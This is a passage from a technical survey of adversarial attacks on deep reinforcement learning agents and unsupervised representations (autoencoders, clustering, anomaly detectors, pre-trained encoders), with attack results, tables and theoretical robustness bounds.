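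Behzadan and Munir (2017), in *Vulnerability of Deep Reinforcement Learning to Policy Induction Attacks*, tested transfer on their own simple version of Pong. They took 100 observations from a DQN's stored experience and looked for perturbations that would make it choose a particular wrong action. More than 70% of the perturbations also affected a second DQN. That figure probably overstates how well such attacks transfer, since the second network had a similar architecture and learned from the same stored experience. Their full attack targeted an agent that was still learning, so it is closer to poisoning than to the attacks on trained agents described here. They also dismissed defensive distillation only because Carlini and Wagner had broken it on classifiers, without testing it on an agent.

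*Demonstration-Guided Observation Attacks on Black-Box Safe Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Robotic Systems* (2026) assumes even less access. The attacker never queries the target controller and has only recordings of a robot doing the task safely, which may come from a different controller. The attacker trains a substitute policy and a model of the safety limits from these recordings, then uses both to choose a perturbation at each step.

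### Choosing when to attack

An attacker who alters every frame wastes effort and risks detection. In *Tactics of Adversarial Attack on Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Lin, Hong and colleagues, 2017), the attacker waits for moments when the agent strongly prefers one action to another. For an agent that outputs probabilities, the measure is

$$c(s_t) = \max_a \pi(a \mid s_t) - \min_a \pi(a \mid s_t)$$

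and the attacker acts only when $c(s_t)$ reaches a chosen threshold. In Pong, the value is low while the ball is far from the paddle and high just before contact. For a DQN, Lin and colleagues again applied a softmax to the Q-values, so the choice of moments depends on the scale of the rewards.

One experiment attacked agents only at chosen time steps, using Carlini and Wagner's attack to make the agent take its least preferred action while changing no pixel value by more than 0.007. Across five Atari games, attacking about 25% of the time steps lowered the score as much as attacking all of them. *Stealthy and Efficient Adversarial Attacks against Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020) attacked far fewer steps. Its attacker predicts how the game will unfold under each possible attack and picks the most damaging one. It needed to attack two steps in Pong and Breakout, and one in the driving simulator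 TORCS.

Lin and colleagues also tested an "enchanting attack", which tries to steer an agent to a particular state. The attacker needs a model that predicts future video frames from a sequence of actions. The attacker samples 2,000 possible sequences, keeps the 400 whose predicted final frame is closest to the target, and samples again around those. After repeating this search to find a plan, the attacker perturbs the current image so that the agent takes the plan's first action, then makes a new plan from the state the agent reaches. With targets up to 40 steps away, the attack succeeded more than 70% of the time in three of the five games. It did worse in Seaquest and Chopper Command, where enemies appear at random and the video model predicted less accurately. The video model's accuracy therefore limited the attack, and the agents in those two games may have been no harder to fool.

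### Changed actions and lost return

By 2020, experiments had clearly shown that attacks work on undefended Atari agents. Zhang and colleagues drove a Pong agent's score from +21 to −21 using a ten-step PGD attack with changes of one brightness level. The same attack also cut a DQN's average score from 34 to 0 in Freeway and from 1,308 to 56 in Bank Heist.

These attacks were designed only to change the agent's preferred action. That worked well in Atari games, but changing an action may barely lower the return. Suppose three actions have expected returns of 10, 9.9 and 2. An attack that moves the agent from the first action to the second succeeds by a classifier's standard but lowers the expected return by only 0.1, while moving it to the third lowers the return by 8. This distinction is easier to miss with continuous actions, because almost any perturbation changes them a little.

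If the attacker knows the agent's Q-function, the natural approach is to look for an altered observation $\hat{s}$ that minimises

$$Q(s, \pi(\hat{s}))$$

The first argument is the true state, because that is where the action will take effect. The second is the action the agent takes when it sees $\hat{s}$. Earlier attacks used the critic from the agent's own training. Zhang and colleagues pointed out that this critic may be inaccurate or have misleading gradients, in which case the attack fails for reasons unrelated to the agent's robustness. Some training methods, including the widely used PPO, learn only the value $V(s)$ of being in a state, not a Q-function. Minimising $V(\hat{s})$ finds an observation that looks like a bad situation, but the agent's response to it may do no harm in the true state.

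Zhang and colleagues designed two attacks that do without the agent's critic. The maximal action difference (MAD) attack moves the agent's action as far as possible. For an agent that samples actions from a normal distribution with mean $\mu(s)$ and fixed covariance $\Sigma$, it maximises

$$\big(\mu(s) - \mu(\hat{s})\big)^\top \Sigma^{-1} \big(\mu(s) - \mu(\hat{s})\big)$$

over the permitted observations $\hat{s}$. Dividing by the covariance means that a shift counts for more in a joint that the agent normally controls precisely. Like other attacks without labels, it cannot start exactly at $s$, so the search adds random noise.

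The robust Sarsa attack builds a new critic. The attacker watches the agent act, records its states, actions and rewards, and trains a network $Q$ to minimise

$$\sum_i \big[r_i + \gamma Q(s'_i, a'_i) - Q(s_i, a_i)\big]^2 + \lambda \sum_i \max_{\hat{a} \in B(a_i)} \big(Q(s_i, \hat{a}) - Q(s_i, a_i)\big)^2$$

The first sum fits the critic to the Bellman equation for the actions the agent takes. The second penalises estimates that jump when the action changes within a small set $B(a_i)$, since such jumps would send the attack in the wrong direction. The attacker then uses the new critic to look for the observation that triggers the most harmful action.

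The two attacks gave very different results on Walker2d, a simulated two-legged robot. The undefended agent averaged 4,620 without an attack and 4,480 under random noise. MAD reduced the average only to 4,469, so moving the action as far as possible did about as much harm as the noise. Robust Sarsa, with the same budget, reduced it to 914. The gap was smaller on Humanoid, where MAD reduced the average from 5,271 to 1,140 and robust Sarsa reduced it to 1,036. MAD is still a common baseline, but the Walker2d result is a reason not to use it alone. *Vulnerability Analysis for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses it alongside attacks that target reward or safety costs directly.

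### Training an agent to attack an agent

Forcing the most damaging action at each step may not do the most damage over a whole episode. The robust Sarsa critic learns from an unattacked agent, so it values each action as if the attack will stop right after it. Suppose one wrong turn loses the agent 5 points, while another loses only 2 but leads to the edge of a cliff. An unattacked agent would walk safely away from the cliff, so the critic rates the first turn as worse, but an attacker who can strike again should choose the second.

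Planning over future steps is what reinforcement learning does. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary*, therefore trained the attacker as an agent too. If the target's policy $\pi$ stays fixed, the attacker can treat the target as part of the environment. The attacker's action is the false observation $\hat{s}$ to display, its reward is the negative of the target's reward, and the next state follows the probabilities

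$$\hat{p}(s' \mid s, \hat{s}) = \sum_a \pi(a \mid \hat{s})\, p(s' \mid s, a)$$

Finding the attack is an ordinary reinforcement learning problem, and its best solution is the worst possible set of perturbations for the target agent. In practice, the attacker is a neural network that reads the true state and outputs a perturbation, which the algorithm clips to the budget. The target acts on the altered observation, and the attacker learns from the resulting rewards using PPO. The method needs no gradients from the target, but it needs many training episodes against it.

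On HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, the robust Sarsa attack reduced the score from 7,117 to 489, and the robot nearly stopped moving. The learned attacker reduced the score to −660 by making the robot run backwards.

Zhang and colleagues showed in a small grid world that agents without neural networks can also be vulnerable. Their agent followed an exact table of the best action for every cell. The attacker could only misreport the agent's position as one of the four neighbouring cells. The agent normally walked straight to its goal, but under attack it repeatedly walked into a trap. The smoothing that defensive distillation aimed for would not help here, because the table is already exact and neighbouring cells call for different actions.

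Learned attackers of this kind struggle with images. Their actions are perturbations, so against an Atari agent they must learn to output thousands of numbers at every step. Sun, Zheng and colleagues (2021), in *Who Is the Strongest Enemy?*, divided the work in a method called PA-AD. A learned network, the "director", decides only which way to push the target's behaviour. For a target that always plays its top action, that means naming one of at most 18 Atari actions. A standard gradient attack, the "actor", then looks for the image $\tilde{s}$ within the budget that maximises

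$$\pi(\hat{a} \mid \tilde{s}) - \max_{a \neq \hat{a}} \pi(a \mid \tilde{s})$$

where $\hat{a}$ is the action that the director named. The director learns which wrong actions lead to disaster later, and the actor handles the pixels. Unlike the end-to-end method, this requires the target's weights.

Sun and colleagues compared the attacks on four undefended robot controllers, giving each attack the same budget on a given robot. The scores are averages over 50 episodes:

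| Attack | Hopper | Walker2d | HalfCheetah | Ant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3,167 | 4,472 | 7,117 | 5,687 |
| Random noise | 2,101 | 3,007 | 5,486 | 5,261 |
| MAD | 1,410 | 2,869 | 1,836 | 1,759 |
| Robust Sarsa | 794 | 1,336 | 489 | 268 |
| Learned end to end | 636 | 1,086 | −660 | −872 |
| PA-AD | 160 | 804 | −356 | −2,580 |

Attacks that account for return do much better than those that only change actions, and learned attacks do even better. PA-AD's largest advantage is on Ant, whose state has 111 dimensions, compared with 11 or 17 in the other environments. On HalfCheetah, the end-to-end attacker is stronger than PA-AD.

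The difference was larger on Atari. With a budget of 0.0002, about a twentieth of a brightness level, a Pong DQN still scored 20 out of 21 under the end-to-end attack. PA-AD reduced its score to −21 with the same budget and number of training steps. In Road Runner, the agent scored 43,615 under the end-to-end attack and 0 under PA-AD. Like the smallest perturbations of Huang and colleagues, these perturbations would disappear in an 8-bit image, so they show how fragile the networks are but don't demonstrate a realistic attack on a camera.

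### Changing what the scene means

All of the attacks so far stay within a small distance of the true observation. Even a budget of 15/255 per pixel only adds visible noise to a street scene, without moving any pedestrians. *Diffusion Guided Adversarial State Perturbations in Reinforcement Learning* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2025) removes the distance limit. Its attack, SHIFT, is meant to produce realistic images that show a different situation.

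SHIFT uses a diffusion model, a network that generates an image by starting from random noise and removing a little of it at a time. The attacker first trains the model on ordinary play to generate the next frame from the last four frames and actions. During the attack, two corrections accompany each denoising step. One moves the unfinished image $\tilde{s}$ in the direction

$$-\nabla_{\tilde{s}} \log Q^\pi\big(s_t, \pi(\tilde{s})\big)$$

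so that the agent's response to the image will be costly in the true state $s_t$. This is the same goal as in the critic-based attacks, but the diffusion model now limits the result to plausible frames instead of nearby ones. The other correction uses an autoencoder trained on real frames, which reproduces unfamiliar images poorly, to steer the image away from anything unrealistic. The diffusion model has to be specific to the game but not to the agent.

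The method has two versions. SHIFT-O generates each frame from the true history. As a car approaches a crossing, it might remove a pedestrian and leave the rest of the street unchanged, so the agent drives on. SHIFT-I generates each frame from the false history the agent has already seen, so it can build a consistent but imaginary journey. In the same example, the agent drives on because the frames show the car already past the crossing.

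Both versions of SHIFT reduced an undefended DQN's Pong score from 21 to −21. In Freeway, SHIFT-O reduced the score from 34.1 to 1.2 and SHIFT-I reduced it to 12.2. In the driving simulator AirSim, the score fell from 40.3 to 9.8 with SHIFT-O and 6.2 with SHIFT-I. The Atari results are no better than those of one-level PGD, since undefended agents were already easy to defeat. Sun, Liu and colleagues designed SHIFT mainly to get past defences that remove small perturbations, and it lowered the score of every defended agent they tested.

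They also ran SHIFT on only a quarter of the time steps. In Freeway, SHIFT-O became much weaker, leaving the agent with a score of 19.6, but SHIFT-I left it with only 6.2. The SHIFT-I result is not comparable with the 25% attack of Lin and colleagues, because the agent never sees the real game. Between the chosen time steps, SHIFT-I still shows the agent imaginary frames that stay consistent with the earlier ones, and only stops steering those frames towards actions that lower its score.

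Both versions can be detected. A pedestrian who vanishes between two frames contradicts the earlier frames, and a single true image would reveal that a journey is imaginary. Sun, Liu and colleagues describe this as a trilemma, in which existing attacks achieve at most two of three goals: changing the meaning of the scene, agreeing with what the agent has already seen, and staying close to the truth.

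SHIFT also changes what counts as a failure. An agent that brakes because of slight noise has misread its input, and making the network less sensitive can address that. An agent that drives on because a false observation shows an empty road has responded correctly to what it was shown. Making the network less sensitive can't address this problem, because a useful policy has to distinguish an empty crossing from an occupied one. The defense instead needs some way to check the observation itself.

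### When an attack fails

A successful attack settles a narrow question. It exhibits perturbations that ruin a particular agent, within a stated budget and with stated access. A failed attack settles much less. If $V_{\pi \circ \nu}$ is the return of policy $\pi$ under attack $\nu$, then for any attack $\hat{\nu}$ that someone tries,

$$\min_\nu V_{\pi \circ \nu} \le V_{\pi \circ \hat{\nu}}$$

The return measured under an attack is only an upper limit on the worst-case return. For the Pong agent that kept 20 points, solving the attacker's objective exactly would have produced the worst possible attack, but training did not come close to that solution. Without the PA-AD result, the agent would have looked almost immune.

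*WMAttack* (Guo, Fu and colleagues, 2026) targets newer agents that learn a model of their environment and use its predictions to choose actions. It searches automatically over types of attack and their settings, starting from settings that worked on similar tasks. On 26 Atari games, it reduced the DreamerV3 agent's normalised reward by an average of 1.034, compared with 0.446 for random search. The perturbation budget was one of the settings under search, so some of the gain may come from larger perturbations rather than better ones. Still, testing with random search alone would have made these agents, like earlier ones, look much more robust than they are.

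Researchers can reduce this risk by attacking each agent in many ways and reporting the lowest return. Zhang and colleagues (2021) took the minimum over six types of attack, with hundreds of separate attackers for a single agent. Learned attackers are still used. *Pessimistic-Behavior / Greedy-Target Q-Learning against Adversarial State Perturbations* (2026) freezes each defended agent and trains a DQN to attack it. But only a proof can guarantee a minimum return, even if every attack tried has failed.

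## Attack experiments on representations learned without labels

Researchers can measure an attack on an agent by the return it costs. An encoder trained without labels has no return and no correct answer, so the attacker must first decide what would count as a mistake. The usual choices are the two label-free goals described in the background. An untargeted attack pushes the embedding away from its clean value:

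$$\max_{\|x'-x\| \le \varepsilon} d\big(f(x'), f(x)\big)$$

A targeted attack pulls it towards the embedding of another input $x_t$:

$$\min_{\|x'-x\| \le \varepsilon} d\big(f(x'), f(x_t)\big)$$

The function $d$ measures the distance between two embeddings. Attacks on autoencoders, clustering models and anomaly detectors adapt the same two ideas to the reconstructions, cluster memberships or scores that these models also produce.

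### Imitating another image's embedding

Sabour, Cao and colleagues (2016), in *Adversarial Manipulation of Deep Representations*, tested the targeted version on 100 random pairs of photographs from ImageNet, a large labelled collection. They altered the first photograph in each pair by at most 10 brightness levels out of 255 per pixel, until a late layer of the network produced nearly the same values for it as for the second. The networks were ordinary classifiers trained with labels, but the attack used none. In the main network, none of the altered photographs kept its original class, and 95% took the class of the photograph they imitated.

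The altered photographs also had ordinary-looking embeddings. In 71% of pairs, the altered photograph and the one it imitated had the same three nearest neighbours among the network's embeddings of real images. A defender who looks for unusual embeddings would therefore probably miss the altered photographs.

The near-linear behaviour of deep networks, which Goodfellow and colleagues used to explain attacks on classifiers, explains these results poorly. When Sabour and colleagues replaced the network with its linear approximation around the original photograph, the attack always left the embedding at about 80% or more of its starting distance from the target. The attack on the original network could at least halve that distance in most layers.

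The attack also worked on untrained networks. With a budget of 10 levels, it reduced the distance to 12% of its starting value both in a late layer of the trained network and in a network with random orthonormal weights. Sabour and colleagues suggested that the weakness may come from the architecture. If so, training without labels would not remove it.

On low-resolution images and hand-drawn characters, the attack sometimes worked only with a budget large enough to make traces of the second image visible. It also often failed on a late layer of a network fine-tuned to recognise photographic styles, perhaps because distances in that layer no longer reflected the general content of an image.

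### Making an autoencoder rebuild the wrong image

An attacker targeting an autoencoder can try to control the image it reconstructs. Kos, Fischer and Song (2017), in *Adversarial examples for generative models*, describe two people who share a VAE to save bandwidth. The sender encodes an image and transmits only the short code, which the receiver decodes. An attacker who has a copy of the VAE, but needs no access to the transmission, offers the sender a picture of a kitten altered so that its code decodes into a request for money.

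Tabacof, Tavares and Valle (2016), in *Adversarial Images for Variational Autoencoders*, looked for the perturbation $\delta$ that minimises

$$\Delta(z_a, z_t) + C\,\|\delta\|$$

where $z_a$ is the code of the altered image and $z_t$ is the code of the target. For a VAE, whose codes are probability distributions, $\Delta$ is the KL divergence between them. There is no fixed budget. The constant $C$ sets how heavily distortion counts, and Tabacof and colleagues tried 100 values of it on each of 25 image pairs from MNIST and from SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers.

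When researchers attacked autoencoders, each gain in the reconstruction's resemblance to the target image required a roughly proportional increase in distortion of the input. They had hoped to find a point where a little more distortion suddenly produced the target. Perturbations of the size that fools classifiers left the reconstructions almost unchanged, and the researchers concluded that autoencoders are much more robust than classifiers.

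Part of that difference comes from the way researchers measure success. Tabacof and colleagues ran the same test on classifiers and found that the logits also changed in proportion to the distortion. The sudden jump appeared only after the softmax turned the logits into probabilities. A classifier's answer changes at a definite point, but a picture of a 3 turns into a picture of an 8 gradually, so someone has to decide when it has become an 8. An attack on the code does not pass through a softmax, so the saturation that protected distilled classifiers from weak attacks would not hinder it.

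Kos and colleagues were more successful, but they used large perturbations. Their attack on the code changed pixels by a root mean square of 0.105 on MNIST, on a scale from 0 to 1, or about 27 brightness levels. On SVHN the figure was 0.051. They compared this with an attack on the decoder's output, which tries to make the reconstruction match the target's. When the target on SVHN was a single image of a zero, attacking the code produced convincing zeros in about 85 of 100 reconstructions, and attacking the output did so in only about 5. The two methods did equally well on MNIST, and the output attack did slightly better on a set of celebrity faces. Tabacof and colleagues had only blurred the reconstructions when they attacked the output, so the best method seems to depend on the model and the data.

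Some of the successes are doubtful because the attack changed how the digit looked to a person as well as how the model responded to it. In a sample of 12 SVHN images, 11 reconstructions looked like the target digit, zero. But two of the altered inputs also looked like zeros to a person, and two more could pass for either zero or the original digit.

Kos and colleagues also tried pushing the code away from its clean value, with no target, but this usually failed. They penalized distortion instead of setting a fixed budget, and the distance between two codes can grow without limit, so the search could keep improving its score by distorting the image further. A fixed budget, as in the formula at the start of this section, prevents this by capping the distortion.

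### Moving points between clusters

Clustering raises a different problem, because the cluster numbers are arbitrary. If an algorithm swaps the names of clusters 1 and 2, every point gets a new number but nothing has gone wrong. Chhabra, Roy and Mohapatra (2019), in *Suspicion-Free Adversarial Attacks on Clustering Algorithms*, therefore compare pairs of points. They write the result as a matrix $Y$ with one row per point, containing a 1 in the column of that point's cluster and zeros elsewhere. The attacker tries to maximise

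$$\|YY^\top - Y'Y'^\top\|_F$$

where $Y'$ is the result after the attack and the norm is the square root of the sum of squared entries. An entry of $YY^\top$ is 1 if two points share a cluster and 0 if they don't. Suppose four points form the clusters {1, 2} and {3, 4}, and an attack moves point 2 into the second cluster. It separates one pair and creates two new ones. Each pair appears twice in the matrix, so six entries change and the measure is $\sqrt{6}$, or about 2.4. Renaming the clusters leaves it at zero.

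The attacker alters a single point, and the defender then reruns the clustering. A point close to the other cluster works best, because moving it shifts the boundary and can put unaltered points in the wrong cluster. Chhabra and colleagues limited the change so that the altered point would be less of an outlier than the most unusual tenth of the data. In a test on small images of handwritten 1s and 4s, altering one image moved 24 of the 363 images to the wrong cluster. On larger images of 2s and 3s, it moved only 2 of 400.

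This attack is close to data poisoning, because the algorithm learns its clusters from the points the attacker has altered. *Is Data Clustering in Adversarial Settings Secure?* (Biggio, Ariu and Pillai, 2018) studied malware samples and handwritten digits and described two other attacks. An attacker can spoil the whole clustering by adding a relatively small share of new points, or can hide a harmful sample inside an existing cluster.

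A deep clustering model is more like a classifier, since it learns once and then assigns new images to fixed clusters. Chhabra, Sekhari and Mohapatra (2022), in *On the Robustness of Deep Clustering Models*, used the untargeted formula on these models, with the cluster probabilities $C(x)$ in place of the embedding:

$$\max_{\|\delta\| \le \varepsilon} \big\|C(x) - C(x+\delta)\big\|$$

The attack used a generator, a network that reads an image and outputs a perturbation for it. Training it required no access to the clustering model's weights but took thousands of queries to that model, each with a batch of 256 images. Once trained, the generator could perturb new images of the same kind without further queries.

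The researchers used true labels only to score the results. SPICE, the most accurate of the six models they tested, put 94% of clean images from STL-10 (a set of colour photographs in ten classes) into the right cluster, but only 16% of attacked ones. On CIFAR-10, CC fell from 79% to 10%, which is no better than chance with ten classes. MiCE was the most robust on STL-10, falling from 62% to 43%. Most attacked images ended up in a few clusters, and SPICE put the majority in its "cat" cluster. An anomaly detector placed in front of the models flagged only 12% to 19% of the attacked images.

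Chhabra and colleagues also attacked Face++, a commercial service that groups photographs of the same person. It returns only group numbers, so they trained a perturbation generator against an open model and sent the altered faces to the service. On 280 photographs of 28 people, the agreement between the service's groups and the true identities fell from about 0.97 to 0.62, on a scale where 1 is perfect. Deep clustering models are therefore vulnerable to transfer attacks, as classifiers and agents are. But attacks transferred poorly between the open models SPICE and CC, where perturbations made for either one had little effect on the other.

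### Disguising anomalies as normal

An anomaly detector has to notice inputs unlike those it learned from. A common design trains an autoencoder on normal data and measures how badly it rebuilds each new input:

$$s(x) = \|x - g(f(x))\|^2$$

Here $f$ is the encoder and $g$ the decoder, and the system raises an alarm when $s(x)$ exceeds a threshold. As *Autoencoders for Anomaly Detection are Unreliable* (2025) points out, this relies on the assumption that anomalies are harder to reconstruct, and many of the applications, such as medical imaging and industrial inspection, are safety-critical. The attacker starts with an anomaly and looks for

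$$\min_{\|x'-x\| \le \varepsilon} s(x')$$

Unlike the other attacks, this one makes the model better at its task. The system fails because the autoencoder accurately reconstructs an input that should be flagged as anomalous.

If an autoencoder always returned the nearest normal input, its unsquared error would be the distance to normal data, and a perturbation could lower that error by at most the perturbation's size. An anomaly at distance 5 would need a perturbation of size at least 3 to get below a threshold of 2. A real autoencoder only approximates this behaviour, and a small perturbation can sometimes lower its error by much more than the perturbation's size.

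*Robustness of Autoencoders for Anomaly Detection Under Adversarial Impact* (Goodge, Hooi and colleagues, 2020) studied this attack with data from a cyber-physical testbed, in which computers control physical equipment. The anomalies were periods when the experimenters had attacked the equipment, and the adversary perturbed the data to make those periods look normal. Here the attacker does have a wrong answer to aim for, "normal", but the detector still learns without labels, which is why Goodge and colleagues found that many defences designed for classifiers do not apply to it.

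### Attacking many systems through one encoder

A developer who needs an image classifier often downloads a public encoder and trains a small network, called a head, on its embeddings. Other developers may use the same encoder for quite different tasks. An attacker can download it too, and so has white-box access to most of each system without knowing anything about the heads. If the attacker can make two embeddings equal, so that $f(x+\delta) = f(x_t)$, then for every head $h$

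$$h\big(f(x+\delta)\big) = h\big(f(x_t)\big)$$

If two images have identical embeddings, retraining the head cannot help, because the head receives no information that distinguishes them. In practice the embeddings are only close, so experiments are needed to determine whether a given head confuses the images.

Two early examples of downstream-agnostic attacks on pre-trained encoders are the pre-trained adversarial perturbations of Ban and Dong (2022) and AdvEncoder, by Zhou and colleagues (2023). Both are untargeted and look for a single perturbation that works on many images. According to *Zero-Sacrifice Persistent-Robustness Adversarial Defense for Pre-trained Encoders* (Lei, Yang and Zhang, 2026), neither method needs the encoder's training data or the downstream data, and such attacks can survive fine-tuning on the user's own data. In one case the paper cites, an undefended system classified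 81.99% of clean images correctly but only 35.58% of attacked ones.

Lei, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Targeted Downstream-Agnostic Attack*, added a target. The attacker chooses a "threat image" $x_t$ and trains a generator $G$ to minimise

$$\alpha\,\big\|f(x+G(x)) - f(x_t)\big\|_2 + \|G(x)\|_2$$

with $\alpha = 2$. The first term pulls each image's embedding towards that of the threat image, and the second keeps the perturbation small. The method also clips the perturbation to a fixed budget, but Lei and colleagues give no number for it, so it is hard to compare their success rates with other results.

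They tested ten small encoders pre-trained on CIFAR-10. Nine had learned without labels, while the tenth, SupCon, uses them. An attack succeeded if the downstream classifier gave the altered image the same class as the threat image. The table shows the average success rate over the ten encoders:

| Attacker's images | CIFAR-10 task | STL-10 task | Animal task |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 100.00% | 93.35% | 60.83% |
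| STL-10 | 99.31% | 94.79% | 88.63% |
| Animal photographs | 99.43% | 95.43% | 97.74% |

A success rate near 100% means the classifier puts almost every image in one class, so its accuracy falls to about 10% on a ten-class task. The attack was weakest with CIFAR-10 images against the animal task, where its success rate ranged from 21% to 98% depending on the encoder. The attacker does not need to know the task, but having images similar to those the system will receive helps.

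An attacker who has never seen the task can use this targeted attack to make a classifier give many images the same label, but may not know in advance which label it will be. For example, a photograph of a spider worked as a threat image in 98% of cases on the CIFAR-10 task, which has no spider class. The classifier had to assign the spider to one of its existing classes, and it put the altered images in the same class.

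Using a separate perturbation for each image was important. When Lei and colleagues replaced the generator with one shared perturbation, the average success rate on the animal task fell from 99.97% to 9.13%. This result is little evidence about the earlier untargeted methods, because pushing many images away from their own classes is easier than moving them all to the same target.

Fine-tuning offered little protection. Lei and colleagues fine-tuned six of the encoders on STL-10, as a downstream user might, then attacked the fine-tuned encoders with generators trained on the original public versions. Average success rates ranged from 84% to 100%. They attribute the high success rates to how little the encoders' weights changed during fine-tuning. A user who trained for longer or on very different data might move the encoder further from the public version.

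The attack also worked on CLIP, an encoder trained on pairs of images and captions that is much larger than the other ten. Success ranged from 68% to 100% across nine combinations of attacker's images and task. This test is the most realistic because many developers build on CLIP, while few would choose an encoder trained only on CIFAR-10. Another experiment used image search instead of classification, and the altered images still usually behaved like the threat image, with average success between 80% and 100%.

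Attacks are less reliable against an encoder that the attacker does not have. A generator trained on a SimCLR encoder succeeded 81% of the time on average against eight other encoders, while one trained on SwAV averaged 56%, with results ranging from 4% to 93%. All of these encoders had the same architecture and training images, which should make attacks transfer more easily than they would between unrelated models.

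### Movement of the embedding and harm to a task

Many of these attacks maximise or minimise a distance between embeddings, but distance is a poor measure of harm. A shift at right angles to a linear classifier's weights has no effect on its output, however large the shift is. But if a classifier uses only the sign of one entry, changing that entry from 0.1 to −0.1 reverses the answer while moving the embedding by just 0.2.

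Experiments also show that an attack can change a representation without harming every task that uses it. Sabour and colleagues moved embeddings a long way in networks with random weights, which had no learned skill to damage. Kos and colleagues trained a digit classifier on the codes of an MNIST autoencoder, then found perturbations that made it always predict the wrong digit they had chosen, reducing its accuracy to 0%. The perturbations affected reconstruction much less, and many of the images decoded from the same codes did not turn into the chosen digit.

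The choice of distance also affects how often the attack succeeds. Lei and colleagues trained their generator with Euclidean distance and then with cosine distance, which compares the directions of two embeddings and ignores their lengths. Against an encoder called MoCo v2+ on the CIFAR-10 task, the Euclidean version succeeded every time and the cosine version never did. Against MoCo v3 on the STL-10 task, the cosine version succeeded 100% of the time and the Euclidean version 73%. A defender who tested only one distance could easily have mistaken a vulnerable system for a robust one.

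The harm from moving an embedding depends on the head, so a bound that links this movement to task errors has to assume something about the head, such as how far each clean embedding lies from the decision boundary.

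## Proofs and certificates for agents

A guarantee for an agent is a lower bound on its return under any permitted perturbation. Attacks give only upper bounds on the worst-case return, so they cannot provide a guarantee. Researchers have proved general theorems about how well any policy can do under attack, and have developed certificates, which are guarantees for one particular trained agent.

### The worst case for a fixed policy

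Most of the theory uses the state-adversarial Markov decision process (SA-MDP), which Zhang and colleagues introduced in 2020. An ordinary Markov decision process is the standard model of an agent's task, with rewards $R(s,a,s')$ and transition probabilities $p(s' \mid s,a)$. The SA-MDP adds an observation attack, in which an adversary shows the agent an observation $\hat{s}$ from the permitted set $B(s)$ in place of the true state $s$. The adversary chooses $\hat{s}$ by a rule that depends only on the current state and does not change over time.

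For a fixed policy $\pi$, let $\tilde{V}(s)$ be the return from state $s$ under the worst such adversary. It satisfies a Bellman equation:

$$\tilde{V}(s) = \min_{\hat{s} \in B(s)} \sum_a \pi(a \mid \hat{s}) \sum_{s'} p(s' \mid s,a)\big[R(s,a,s') + \gamma \tilde{V}(s')\big]$$

This equation has a minimum over observations instead of the usual maximum over actions, because the policy is fixed and only the adversary chooses. Each time the right-hand side is applied to a guess for $\tilde{V}$, the largest error shrinks by a factor of at most $\gamma$, so repeating this from any starting guess converges to the true worst case. Measuring a policy's robustness is therefore no harder than ordinary dynamic programming when the problem is small enough to fit in a table. An Atari game has far too many states for this, so experimenters train attackers instead.

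Choosing a policy is harder than evaluating one. An ordinary Markov decision process always has a policy that is optimal from every state, and this policy can be deterministic. Zhang and colleagues used a three-state example to show that neither is guaranteed in an SA-MDP.

### A three-state counterexample

The agent can stay or move, and moving takes it from state 1 to 2, from 2 to 3, and from 3 back to 1. It earns 1 for moving out of state 1 or for staying in state 2 or 3, and nothing otherwise. The discount factor is 0.99, and the adversary may display any of the three states at any time.

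Without an attack, the best policy moves when it sees state 1 and stays when it sees state 2 or 3. It earns a reward of 1 at every step, for a return of $1/(1-0.99) = 100$. The adversary defeats it by displaying state 2 when the agent is in state 1, and state 1 when the agent is anywhere else. The agent then takes the wrong action at every step and earns nothing. A policy that picks between the two actions with a coin flip earns 0.5 per step on average, whatever the adversary displays, because exactly one of them is rewarded in each state.

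| Policy, under the worst attack | From state 1 | From state 2 | From state 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best policy without an attack | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Always stay | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Always move | 33.67 | 33.00 | 33.33 |
| Flip a coin | 50 | 50 | 50 |

There are eight deterministic policies. Six of them respond differently to different states, and the adversary can reduce all six to zero with the same attack. The other two, shown in the table, each do worse than the coin flip from at least one state.

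No memoryless policy is best from every starting state either. To match the 100 that "always stay" earns from states 2 and 3, an agent must never move when it is in either state. If it ever moves on seeing state 1, the adversary can show it state 1 while it is in state 2 or 3 and sometimes make it leave. So it must also stay on seeing state 1, and then it earns nothing when it starts there, whereas the coin-flip policy earns 50. A designer who knows where episodes begin can still compare policies by their worst-case return from that state.

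### How much return an attack can remove

The coin-flipping policy loses nothing under attack because it acts the same way whatever it sees. Zhang and colleagues generalised this into a bound. It uses the total variation distance $D_{TV}$ between two action distributions, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between their probabilities. Distributions of (0.6, 0.4) and (0.5, 0.5), for example, are 0.1 apart. If $V(s)$ is the policy's return without an attack, then

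$$\max_s \big[V(s) - \tilde{V}(s)\big] \le \alpha \max_s \max_{\hat{s} \in B(s)} D_{TV}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid s), \pi(\cdot \mid \hat{s})\big)$$

$$\alpha = 2\Big[1 + \frac{\gamma}{(1-\gamma)^2}\Big] \max |R|$$

With $\gamma = 0.99$ and rewards between 0 and 1, the constant is $2 \times (1 + 9{,}900) = 19{,}802$. No policy can lose more than 100 in total discounted reward in that setting, so the bound is informative only when the distance stays below about 0.005 for every state and every permitted observation. The squared term arises because an attacker has about 100 steps that matter, and changing a single action can reduce the total by up to about 100 steps' worth of reward.

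Few useful agents would meet that condition. A DQN always takes its highest-valued action, so the distance is 0 if no permitted observation changes the action and 1 if any does. For an agent that samples from a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$, shifting the mean by $d$ gives a distance of $2\Phi(d/2\sigma) - 1$, where $\Phi(x)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below $x$. This distance stays under 0.005 only if no perturbation moves the mean by more than about 1.3% of $\sigma$.

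The bound is therefore more useful for showing what training should reduce than as a guarantee. Zhang and colleagues used it to justify penalising changes in the action distribution during training. The bound depends on the agent's actual outputs over all permitted observations, so a defence that only hides gradients does not improve it.

### When the ordinary optimal policy is already robust

In the three-state example, the adversary can make any state look like any other. Most budgets are much tighter. Changing a Pong frame by one brightness level, for example, does not move the ball. In *Towards Optimal Adversarial Robust Q-learning with Bellman Infinity-error*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024) therefore assume that the optimal action at a state $s$ is also optimal at every state in $B(s)$. Here "optimal" means optimal under $Q^*$, the exact solution of the Bellman equation, not under a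 network's estimate of it.

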